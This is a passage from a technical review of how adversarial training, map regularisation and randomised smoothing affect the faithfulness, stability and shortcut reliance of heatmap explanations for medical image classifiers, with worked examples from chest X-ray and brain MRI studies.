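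The two studies are compatible because they used different heatmaps. A plain gradient describes the model's response close to the actual image, which is where adversarial training changes the model's behavior. Integrated gradients also includes responses along the path from a blank image to the actual one, and most of that path lies far outside the range of perturbations used in training. This probably explains some of the remaining leakage, although Yang and colleagues did not test it.

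The 37% may overstate the improvement because their measure is an absolute amount. Integrated gradients always add up to a change in the model's score, so a hardened model with smaller scores would leak less even if the same share of its attribution fell on the wrong block.

### Does hardening make shortcuts worse?

Hardening can also change how much a model relies on a shortcut, and not always for the better. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, worked out the effect for linear models that predict a number $y$ from features $x$ with weights $\theta$. The largest error that an attacker can cause is

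$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left|y-\langle x+\delta,\theta\rangle\right| = \left|y-\langle x,\theta\rangle\right|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$$

The last term is the Euclidean length of the weight vector for an ℓ2 budget ($q = 2$) and the sum of the weights' absolute values for a per-pixel budget ($q = 1$).

Suppose a sign of disease and a shortcut nearly always occur together, and each has the value 1 when present. A model can give the sign of disease a weight of 1, or give each a weight of 0.5. The prediction is the same, but splitting the weight reduces the ℓ2 attacker's damage from ε to 0.71ε. The per-pixel attacker's damage stays at ε, so per-pixel training gives the model no reason to split. But if the shortcut is three times as strong, a weight of one third on the shortcut alone gives the same prediction and reduces even the per-pixel attacker's damage to 0.33ε. In this analysis,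 ℓ2 training encourages shortcuts in general, while per-pixel training encourages only those stronger than the sign of disease.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 hardened networks on everyday photographs. In one test, they measured how much accuracy each network lost when objects were pasted onto random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from their own class. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks lost more than their standard counterparts, as did five of the ten trained with a per-pixel budget. One ℓ2-trained network lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard version. In a test with land birds and water birds on mismatched backgrounds, all ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten per-pixel ones did worse than standard networks.

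They also tinted small photographs with a faint colour that predicted the label. The more reliable the tint, the more accurate the networks were under attack. A model can therefore pass an attack test partly because it uses a reliable shortcut, if the test images also contain it.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found exceptions. Per-pixel perturbations can reduce reliance on a shortcut when its link with the label is moderate, or even when the link is very strong, if the real evidence is easier to separate than the shortcut. These results come from linear models and artificial data with two features, so they can suggest predictions about medical images but cannot confirm them.

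### The chest drain

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. Many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" therefore show a drain, and a model can learn to detect the tube. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a model with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The patients without drains include those not yet treated, for whom a diagnosis matters most.

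A drain is a long tube, usually with a bright stripe. An untreated pneumothorax may show only a thin line at the edge of the lung, with slightly darker space beyond it, so the drain is likely to be the stronger feature and the easier one to separate. If Moayeri and colleagues are right, both kinds of hardening could then increase the model's reliance on the drain. Wang and colleagues' argument implies that the outcome for per-pixel training also depends on how often drains and the diagnosis occur together.

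A drain appears in 75% of the pneumothorax training images in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) and in 100% of those in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). Per-pixel hardening might help in the first case but is much less likely to help in the second, where every patient with the disease has a drain. Training a standard and a hardened model on the same X-rays and comparing their accuracy on patients without drains would test this.

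A sharper map is most likely to expose this shortcut if it traces the chest drain. A coarse Grad-CAM map may cover the whole side of the chest, including both the drain and the trapped air, so a radiologist can easily mistake it for a map of the disease. That mistake is much less likely with a fine map that follows the drain out through the chest wall.

A sharper map can also hide a model's use of a chest drain as a shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung. The end of the drain often lies close to the edge of the collapsed lung. If a very sparse map keeps only a few pixels near that end, a radiologist may assume that the model has found the lung edge, because the map doesn't show the rest of the tube.

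Some shortcuts have no specific location. Portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move, may give the whole image a different contrast. If the difference is smaller than the perturbation budget, hardening may stop the model from using it, and a clean map would then be accurate. If the difference is larger, the model can keep relying on it, but the map spreads that reliance across the scan and draws attention to wherever it is brightest. A model can also treat the absence of a drain as evidence of health, which a heatmap has no obvious way to show.

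For these cases, researchers can examine the features inside the model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* describes an audit with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits another model's internal activity into separate features. For each feature, an AI auditor receives a row of X-rays marked where the feature is most active, then scores the feature from 0 (clear evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (a clear shortcut). Seeing several patients' X-rays can make it clear that a feature tracks a tube, when one bright spot near the lung would be ambiguous. To establish that the feature affects the diagnosis, researchers still have to switch it off and check whether the output changes.

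### Training a model to have a better map

Some researchers build the map into the training objective rather than study how ordinary hardening changes it. *SCAAT* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses an adversarial attack that may change only the pixels with low scores in the model's gradient map, and training penalises any change in the prediction. The next attack may cover a larger share of the pixels if the model still classifies the attacked image correctly, and a smaller share if it doesn't.

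On small images of lymph node tissue, the method reached an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.928 for standard training, so it did not reduce accuracy. Its faithfulness score rose from 78 to 1,030. This score divides the drop in the prediction after scrambling the highest-ranked regions by the drop after scrambling the lowest-ranked ones. The score rose because the second drop fell from 0.0032 to 0.00023. The first drop, calculated by multiplying the published scores by the second drop, barely changed, from about 0.25 to 0.24.

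Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from making the model ignore what its map already ranked low, which is what the training rewards. That is a gain in one respect, because dark areas on the map now have less influence on the answer. But the highlighted regions did not become more important, and on small everyday photographs their effect fell from about 0.48 to 0.17 by the same calculation.

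The method could also reinforce a shortcut. If the map highlights a chest drain early in training, the attack perturbs the faint lung edge but not the drain, so the model learns to ignore the edge and rely even more on the drain. The final map would be sparse and faithful, but the model would be worse at finding untreated patients, who have no drain.

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial training with requirements that the Grad-CAM map stay the same under attack and resemble a reference picture of where the important content is. The reference is a greyscale copy of the photograph, which avoids paying experts to draw one.

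A medical version would need a different reference. X-rays are already greyscale, so the current reference would be the scan itself. Training would then reward the model for highlighting bone, metal markers and drains, which are bright, and discourage it from highlighting trapped air, which is dark.

The method greatly improved robustness on eight sets of ordinary and wildlife photographs, but the explanation scores were mixed. On seven of the eight sets, removing the highlighted regions lowered the model's confidence more than it did after standard training. Keeping only those regions preserved less of its confidence, also on seven of the eight. The highlighted regions therefore mattered more to the answer, but a doctor who looked only at them would miss more of the evidence the model uses.

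### When localisation and faithfulness part ways

In 2022, a benchmark on chest X-rays compared seven heatmap methods with outlines drawn by radiologists for ten findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its overlap with the reference outlines was lower than that of a separate group of radiologists, by 24% on average and by 76% for lung lesions. The heatmaps were worst for small findings and those with complicated shapes. The models detected tubes and other support devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the heatmaps overlapped poorly with these devices.

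The benchmark measured only localisation, so its results could not show whether the heatmap method or the model was at fault. It also tested only standard models. Later medical studies, such as Poolpol and colleagues', have moved towards testing the model's response as well as localisation, and a brain-MRI study from October 2026 measured both on the same models.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Their method rewards a model when flipping or cropping a scan changes its Grad-CAM map in the same way. It does not use adversarial training.

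| Measure | Standard training | With map regularisation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% | Slightly better |
| Hottest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% | Better |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | Better |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | Better |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 | Worse |
| Removal by region (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 | None |

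Both localisation measures improved for all three tumour types, but the faithfulness measures gave conflicting results. The changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the typical variation between groups of patients, and each model was trained with only one random seed. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that faithfulness got worse or that it improved along with localisation. A change in the models' confidence could also have moved insertion and deletion in opposite directions, as it did for Nourelahi and colleagues' hardened models.

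Most strikingly, both models identified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the hottest point of the map fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases. Earlier work had shown that a model can predict the tumour type in this dataset from the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice alone. The pituitary gland sits at the base of the brain, so a slice through it looks different from most others. The maps that miss the tumour may be poor explanations, or they may be accurate explanations of a model that recognises the slice. Akter and colleagues do not claim to know which. If the model does recognise the slice, training it to produce maps that highlight the tumour would hide the problem from the people best placed to notice it.

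## Whether the map holds still when the image barely changes

Two X-rays of the same patient, taken a second apart, differ by a little sensor noise. A model can give both the same diagnosis but highlight a different part of the lung in each, although a radiologist would expect both the diagnosis and the heatmap to stay the same. Localisation and faithfulness scores don't usually reflect this, because researchers compute them on a single version of each image.

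### The same diagnosis with a different map

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for perturbations that changed the heatmap as much as possible while keeping the predicted label. They used 512 everyday photographs that a standard network had classified correctly. In their published examples, changes of at most eight grey levels moved the highlight to parts of the picture that no person would consider important. Gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were all vulnerable. They worried, among other things, about a doctor who uses a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy. If someone had tampered with the image, the doctor could sample the wrong tissue and would get no warning, because the diagnosis would not have changed.

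An attacker can even choose what the map shows. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered a photograph so that its heatmap spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six heatmap methods on 100 images each. No classification changed, and the network's output typically moved by about 0.001. These early attacks needed full access to the model, but Pesce and Wei (2025), in *eXIAA*, changed the maps of two photograph classifiers using only the models' predictions and heatmaps.

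Radiology models have the same weakness. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues trained two standard networks to detect five findings on chest X-rays. They then perturbed 202 test X-rays to pull each heatmap towards a square in the top right corner, where there is usually nothing to diagnose. The models' average AUROC stayed at 0.88. The team compared the maps using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones. The new maps scored at most 0.51 against the originals. Against the corner square, they scored 0.65 for Grad-CAM and at least 0.82 for the six other methods.

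Two radiologists then tried to pick the altered X-ray in each of 270 pairs. One found it in 44.8% of pairs and the other in 23.3%. Guessing would have found about half, and 23.3% is much too low to be bad luck. That reader may have seen a difference and mistaken the altered image for the original, or may have left many pairs unanswered. Either way, the result is weaker evidence than it looks for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that experts can hardly see the changes.

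Maps can also shift without an attacker. *CAMEO* (2026) added faint random noise to 3,000 skin images three times each and compared the Grad-CAM maps. The average similarity was 0.758, and 24.8% of the images fell below 0.7, the cut-off for calling a map unstable. That cut-off is a judgement call and lies close to the average, so a slightly different one would change the percentage a lot.

### Why a small change can move the whole map

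A network with one ReLU unit can output the larger of two pixels by computing $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. If the pixels are 0.51 and 0.50, the output is 0.51 and the gradient map gives all the importance to the first pixel. If each pixel then changes by 0.01, to 0.50 and 0.51, the output is still 0.51, but the map gives all the importance to the second pixel.

A gradient map can change even when the image barely does, because the ReLU function has a kink where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The map shows the slopes of the model's output with respect to each pixel, so it changes when those slopes change, even if the output doesn't. The rate at which a slope changes is called curvature.

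Bhusal and colleagues derive the connection for a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(\langle w, x\rangle)$, where $w$ holds the weights and $H$ is a smooth activation function. Write $s = \langle w, x\rangle$ for the weighted sum of the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient map is

$$M(x) = H'(s)\,w$$

For a slightly different image $x'$ with weighted sum $s'$, only the factor $H'$ changes, so

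$$\|M(x')-M(x)\| = |H'(s')-H'(s)|\,\|w\|$$

The slope $H'$ cannot change by more than its fastest rate of change, $\sup|H''|$, times the distance between $s$ and $s'$. That distance is at most $\|w\|\,\|x'-x\|$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Putting these together gives

$$\|M(x')-M(x)\| \;\le\; \sup_z|H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|$$

The map can move by at most the product of the activation's largest curvature, the squared length of the weight vector and the size of the change in the image. For the logistic function, the largest curvature is about 0.096. With weights of length 2 and an image change of length 0.1, the limit is 0.096 × 4 × 0.1, or about 0.038. Halving the weights cuts this limit to a quarter.

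Integrated gradients have a similar bound, with an extra term that does not depend on curvature. The method multiplies the average gradient by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the map changes a little whenever the pixels do, even for a linear model.

The one-layer bound doesn't cover the problem that matters most to a doctor, which is a highlight moving from one place to another. In the one-layer model, every gradient map is the same list of weights multiplied by a single number, so after the usual rescaling all the maps would look identical on the screen. A highlight can only move in a network with more units, such as the one in the two-pixel example.

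Dombrowski and colleagues proved a bound that covers deeper networks. They consider the surface formed by all images that get the same output, and scale the gradient to length 1 so that only its direction counts. For two nearby images $p$ and $p_0$ on that surface, and under some technical conditions,

$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta\,C\,d(p,p_0)$$

where $n$ is the scaled gradient, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's largest curvature, $d$ is the distance along the surface and $C$ depends on the weights. The theorem applies to softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$. A smaller β rounds the kink more and lowers the limit. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the limit disappears.

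This suggests fixing the problem by computing the heatmap on a rounded copy of the network, which needs no retraining. In the two-pixel example with β = 10, the importance is split 52.5% to 47.5% before the change and 47.5% to 52.5% after it. This is much steadier, and arguably describes two nearly equal pixels more fairly. Dombrowski and colleagues found that rounding recovered the original maps of manipulated images, and that attackers who knew about the rounding found the maps harder to manipulate. The drawback is that the map describes the rounded copy, whose output in the example is 0.574, rather than the real network, whose output is 0.51.

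According to the one-layer bound, hardening should make the map more stable because it shrinks the weights. The prediction is less clear for deep networks, because the first-order penalty in adversarial training limits the size of the gradient but does not directly limit how quickly its direction changes.

### One network design, trained three ways

Bhusal and colleagues tested this by training the same network three ways: normally, adversarially, and adversarially with an added smoothing block. They used the clothing and photograph datasets from their sparsity measurements, none of which are medical.

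The smoothing block sits after the first group of layers, which produces a stack of small grids called feature maps.

1. Blur each grid separately with a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter.
2. Mix the blurred grids with learned weights, one position at a time.
3. Add the result to the original grids.

Suppose a row of a grid reads 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 and the filter averages neighbours with weights ¼, ½ and ¼. The blurred row is 0, 2, 4, 2, 0. If the mixing step leaves the blurred row unchanged, the block adds it to the original row and outputs 0, 2, 12, 2, 0. The spike remains, but the values beside it are no longer zero, so a tiny shift in the image causes a less abrupt change. The block is present during both training and use.

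| Images | Clean, standard | Clean, hardened | Clean, hardened and smoothed | Attacked, standard | Attacked, hardened | Attacked, hardened and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| Small photographs | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Larger photographs | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |

On the larger photographs, smoothing lowered accuracy by a further 4.2 points, and the resulting model still failed on most attacked images. The training attack may have been poorly tuned. Its step size was 2/255, twice the total budget of 1/255, so every step moved the pixels to the edge of the allowed range. Results on this dataset are weak evidence of how a well-hardened model would behave.

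Smoothing kept the sparsity that hardening had produced. The Gini index of the smoothed model stayed within 0.01 of the hardened model's on all three datasets, for both gradient maps and integrated gradients.

Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness with ROAD, which fills removed pixels with a blend of their neighbours, and the results were mixed. Hardening raised the score for integrated gradients from 0.42 to 0.49 on the small photographs and from 0.33 to 0.40 on the larger ones, but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.31 on clothing. Smoothing changed the score for gradient maps most on the larger photographs, raising it from 0.13 to 0.19.

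Input-side stability, one of two stability measures used, is the structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps before and after adding random noise to the image that does not change the prediction. The standard model had the least stable maps on every dataset. Hardening made the maps more stable, and smoothing improved stability further, most of all on the larger photographs.

*Output-side stability* compares the change in the map with the change in the model's output. On this measure, the ranking reversed. The table gives the ratio Bhusal and colleagues report, where lower is better.

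| Images | Heatmap | Standard | Hardened | Hardened and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Clothing | Integrated gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| Small photographs | Gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Small photographs | Integrated gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| Larger photographs | Gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Larger photographs | Integrated gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

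The standard model scores best in every row. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that hardening makes maps sparser and steadier under noise but less stable relative to the output. They present smoothing as a way to recover the lost stability.

For gradient maps, smoothing recovered about two thirds of the loss on clothing and four fifths on the larger photographs, but almost none on the small photographs. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The paper gives the smoothed model's integrated-gradients score on the small photographs as 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another, a discrepancy nearly as large as the effect of hardening in the same row. If the lower figure is correct, the smoothed model scores better than the standard one.

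The scores also depended on the type of filter. On the larger photographs, a filter that takes a plain average of neighbouring values gave gradient maps a score of 2.52, better than the standard model. On clothing, a median filter gave the best gradient score (10.01) and the worst integrated-gradients score (11.94).

### Is the trade-off real?

The output-side measure comes from Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. They argued that an explanation ought to change when the model's behaviour changes, so a fair measure should allow for that. For an image $x$ with map $M(x)$ and class scores $z(x)$, they define relative output stability as

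$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'}\;\frac{\left\|\dfrac{M(x)-M(x')}{M(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\;\epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The maximum runs over slightly altered images $x'$ that get the same predicted label. The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a high value means an unstable map.

Agarwal and colleagues used the measure to compare seven explanation methods on the same model, with tabular data on loans, bail and income. For any given altered input, all the methods share the same divisor. When researchers compare two differently trained models, the divisor also differs, and hardening is meant to make the output change less.

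In a hypothetical example, a slight change to a scan alters a standard model's map by 40% and its output by 0.20. Dividing the map change by the output change gives a ratio of 0.40 / 0.20 = 2.0. The same change to the scan alters a hardened model's map by 22% and its output by 0.10, for a ratio of 0.22 / 0.10 = 2.2. Lower is better on this measure, so the hardened model scores worse even though its map changed only about half as much.

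A modest reduction in how much the output changes could produce the published differences. The largest increase in the table, 27% for integrated gradients on clothing, would require only a 21% smaller change in the output if the map's percentage change stayed the same. Bhusal and colleagues do not report the two parts of the ratio separately, so nobody can check which one changed.

The numerator also penalizes sparse maps, because it uses each pixel's percentage change. A faint pixel going from 0.001 to 0.003 has changed by 200%, while a bright one going from 0.50 to 0.60 has changed by 20%. The faint pixel dominates the score even though nobody could see its change on a screen. Maps from hardened models have more of these faint pixels.

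The input-side measure may instead overstate stability. Two sparse maps with highlights in different places still share a large dark background, which SSIM counts as agreement. The comparison also used random noise, whereas relative output stability takes the worst case among the altered images. A hardened model's maps could stay steady under most noise but change sharply for a few particular changes to the image.

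The evidence therefore does not establish that hardening makes maps less stable. The noise results suggest the opposite, and the shrinking divisor is enough to explain the rest. The relevant measure for a clinician is how far the visible highlight moves when the scan barely changes. Researchers could measure this by the overlap between the highest-ranked pixels before and after the scan is altered, and report the change in the model's output alongside it.

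### What 65 graduate students thought of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also showed 65 graduate students, all with at least a year of computer vision experience, gradient maps from all three models for 20 images of clothing and small photographs. Without knowing which model had produced which map, the students rated their agreement with two statements about the maps from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

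| Statement | Standard | Hardened | Hardened and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Based on this map, I trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

Hardening raised trust by about one point, from disagreement to roughly neutral. Smoothing added only 0.06, which is too little to matter in practice, although the paper reports it as highly significant. The students noticed the effect of smoothing more when they saw the maps side by side, where 58% found the smoothed model's map the most comprehensible, 27% chose the hardened model's and 15% the standard model's. Several described the hardened maps as sharp but missing parts of the object.

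These ratings do not measure stability. Each student saw one map per image and model, never the maps for two nearly identical images, so the students could not have noticed instability. The raters also were not clinicians, and judging whether a map follows the edge of a collapsed lung takes medical training that judging whether it follows the outline of a shirt does not. The second statement measures how much trust the students reported, not whether their reliance would be appropriate.

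### The heatmap method changes the result

A hospital checking whether a model's explanations are stable also needs to know which heatmap method was tested. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including tuberculosis and COVID-19. All three reached an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers used two relatives of Grad-CAM to produce heatmaps for 2,430 X-rays that every network classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning. They then measured how much each network's highlighted areas overlapped before and after.

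| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks like the most stable model when the maps come from LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does when they come from Grad-CAM++. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with the other. A vendor could truthfully advertise the higher figure and omit the lower one.

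This experiment changed the model and kept the images the same, so it does not show how the maps would change under noise or an attack. But the warning very likely still applies, since the two methods combine the same gradients in different ways. Bhusal and colleagues tested only gradient maps and integrated gradients, so their results may not hold for the Grad-CAM overlays that many medical studies use.

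Vision transformers divide their attention among the patches of an image in shares that add up to 1, and software can display those shares as a heatmap. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that training which steadied gradient maps often failed to steady these attention maps and sometimes made them less stable. They trace the problem to the rule that the shares must add up to 1. When they removed that rule, the training steadied the attention maps too.

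### Training the map to stay the same

Adversarial training asks for a stable answer and leaves the map to follow. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) adds the map to the training objective. It computes integrated gradients of the loss $L$, using the original image $x$ as the baseline and an altered image $\tilde{x}$ as the endpoint. Integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the two ends, so

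$$L(\tilde{x}) = L(x) + \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x,\tilde{x})$$

Adversarial training minimises the worst case of this sum. The new objective, IG-NORM, replaces it with a sum of absolute values:

$$L(x) + \lambda\,\max_{\tilde{x}}\,\sum_i \left|\mathrm{IG}_i(x,\tilde{x})\right|$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a change to a scan raises the loss by 0.3 through one region and lowers it by 0.3 through another. The total loss is the same, so adversarial training has nothing to correct. IG-NORM counts a penalty of 0.6, because the balance of evidence has shifted. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) accordingly describes stable attribution as an extension of the usual robust-training objective.

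For very small budgets, the extension adds nothing. If the gradient is constant within the budget, the worst perturbation raises the loss through every pixel, so no contributions cancel. With λ = 1, both objectives then reduce to the gradient penalty $L(x) + \varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$. IG-NORM adds a further penalty only where the gradient changes within the budget, which happens in high-curvature regions, where maps are most likely to change abruptly.

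The heatmaps a doctor would see normally start from a black baseline, so IG-NORM's penalty also doesn't measure the difference between two of them. *FAR* (2020) gives a general formula that allows any heatmap method and any measure of distance between maps, with IG-NORM as a special case. One objective in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) directly compares the integrated-gradients maps of the original and altered images, and also includes the ordinary adversarial loss.

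Training for steadier maps takes extra computation, because calculating how the map would change with each weight requires second derivatives. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) compared several kinds of training by attacking the maps of 500 small photographs. IG-NORM's maps resisted the attacks best, but it trained slowly, lost accuracy and was sensitive to the network's starting weights. Adversarial training took less computation and gave maps about as robust as those from the paper's own smoothing penalty, which were clearly more robust than those from standard training. This is better evidence for hardening than the noise tests, since the attacks targeted the maps directly.

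Penalising curvature directly made training about four times slower, so Mehrpanah and colleagues looked for a faster method. They show that a larger learning rate, meaning bigger weight updates at each step, also tends to produce a network with less curvature, with almost no extra computation. Their proof assumes a smooth loss and training that has nearly converged, but experiments with a convolutional network and a transformer were consistent with its result for gradient maps.

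The choice of attack during training matters too. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training*, by Chen and colleagues, also rewards steady Grad-CAM maps and adds only 16% to training time. But its training perturbations are chosen to damage the prediction as much as possible, so the model never trains against perturbations aimed at the map, which may be quite different.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, object to Grad-CAM penalties because, if the maps do not show what the model uses, training can make them agree while the model still switches between different evidence. Their method instead covers and uncovers regions of the original image to find a small set that supports the answer, then trains the model to rely on the matching regions after the image is flipped or rotated.

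On photographs from 100 classes, the method raised a stability score from 0.14 to 0.27 and lowered accuracy by only 0.28 points. Insertion and deletion scores improved by more than half. Part of that gain was predictable, because the method searches for regions using almost the same criterion that those two tests measure. The method does not defend against adversarial changes, and some of its transformations would need care in medicine, since mirroring a chest X-ray, for example, puts the heart on the wrong side.

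### Steady and wrong

A program that highlighted the same spot on every chest X-ray would be perfectly stable but useless to a doctor. Zhang and colleagues showed that real heatmaps can come close to this. They altered X-rays to reverse the model's answers while keeping its heatmaps the same. The average AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.01, but the maps' similarity to the originals stayed at or above 0.76. On one X-ray, the predicted probability of a partly collapsed lung dropped from 67.1% to 2%, while the highlight hardly changed. They also tested altered images on a commercial prototype without access to its internals. Its AUROC fell by 8.6%, and the similarity of its maps stayed above 0.88.

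A map that stays the same when the diagnosis changes may still be accurate, because the model may use the same patch of lung to reach either answer. But a doctor who takes the highlight as confirmation would get that confirmation even when the diagnosis is wrong.

A stable map can also highlight the wrong area. In *CAMEO*, 1,559 of the 3,000 skin images had more than 40% of the heatmap's weight at the edge of the picture, away from the lesion. Only 744 had unstable maps, so at least 815 images had a stable map that still put much of its weight on the background.

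Hardening could make a model's reliance on a shortcut more consistent. If a hardened model relies on a chest drain, its heatmap might highlight the drain just as clearly after noise, after an attack and on a repeat X-ray, because small perturbations cannot hide it. Stability tests would not expose the shortcut, because removing the drain from the image is a far larger change than any they make.

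## Randomised smoothing and certified heatmaps

Noise tests and attacks can reveal that a diagnosis or heatmap is unstable, but one that passes them could still change under a perturbation nobody tried. Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the model's diagnoses of noisy copies of a scan, guarantees that the resulting diagnosis will not change under any perturbation up to a certain size. Researchers have since applied the same idea to heatmaps.

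### From noisy copies to a certified radius

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the guarantee in its tightest form, which holds for any model. Pixel brightness here runs from 0 to 1, and the noise at every pixel is Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

1. Make 100 noisy copies of the scan, run the model on each and note the most common answer.
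2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the model gives that answer.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound $p$ on the true probability of the answer, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p$ is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise, return the answer with its certified radius.

With two classes, the radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below $R$ can change the majority answer. If σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.9, then $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32.

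The noisy copies form a cloud around the scan, and a perturbation shifts the whole cloud. We know only that the model classifies 90% of the cloud as "disease". The worst case is a flat boundary between the two classes, at right angles to the shift. In any given direction, 10% of a Gaussian cloud lies more than 1.28 standard deviations (1.28σ) from its centre, so the boundary is that far away. A shift of that length puts the centre of the cloud on the boundary, leaving half the cloud in each class. With any other boundary, reaching an even split would take a shift at least as long.

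The radius depends on the number of copies because it is calculated from a lower confidence bound on the proportion that agree. If 90 of 100 copies agree, the bound is only about 0.775 and the radius is 0.19. If 90,000 of 100,000 agree, the bound is 0.897 and the radius is just under 0.32. Even if all 100,000 agree, the radius is only about 4σ.

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one everyday photograph, but only 0.15 seconds to make a prediction from 100 copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up, and *RRISE* (2026) saves time by replacing thousands of noisy evaluations with one pass through a second network. The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 allowed larger radii but lowered accuracy from 67% to 44%.

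### What the radius covers

A radius of 0.32 is small for a whole scan. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a 256 by 256 greyscale image, changes each pixel by 0.32/256, about a third of one grey level out of 255. An attacker who may change every pixel by 4/255, as in the attack on Najafi and colleagues' fracture detectors, can reach an ℓ2 length of 4.0 on an image of this size, more than 12 times the certified radius. The smoothed model might still resist such an attack, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

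The same radius allows much larger changes in a small area. An attacker who alters only a 10 by 10 patch can change each of its pixels by about eight grey levels, and the certificate still rules out a different answer.

The guarantee covers only the diagnosis. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to a model that answers questions about medical images. The vote is over the final answers, so the written reasoning could differ from one noisy copy to another. In *CalCErt* (2026), Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues point out that a model's confidence can also become badly wrong while its answer stays correct.

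They tried to bound that error for 11 medical image tasks at a radius of 0.1. On the eight tasks where the test images resembled the calibration images, their bound held in at least 90% of confidence ranges. But for the two smaller transformers, the bound differed from the actual error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, which is too loose to be of much use to a doctor who reads "80% confident". The method also estimates the largest possible change in confidence from the gradient at one point, so the bound is an approximation, not a strict guarantee.

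Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to even and make the model abstain, so an attacker may not need to change the answer.

### Which model the heatmap explains

A hospital that uses randomised smoothing runs two models in a sense. The underlying network $F$ scores each noisy copy, and the smoothed model combines the results. A gradient map of $F$ on the clean scan explains a classifier that the hospital does not use for the diagnosis. If the smoothed model averages the scores, the correct gradient is

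$$\nabla G(x) = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[F(x+\epsilon)] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla F(x+\epsilon)]$$

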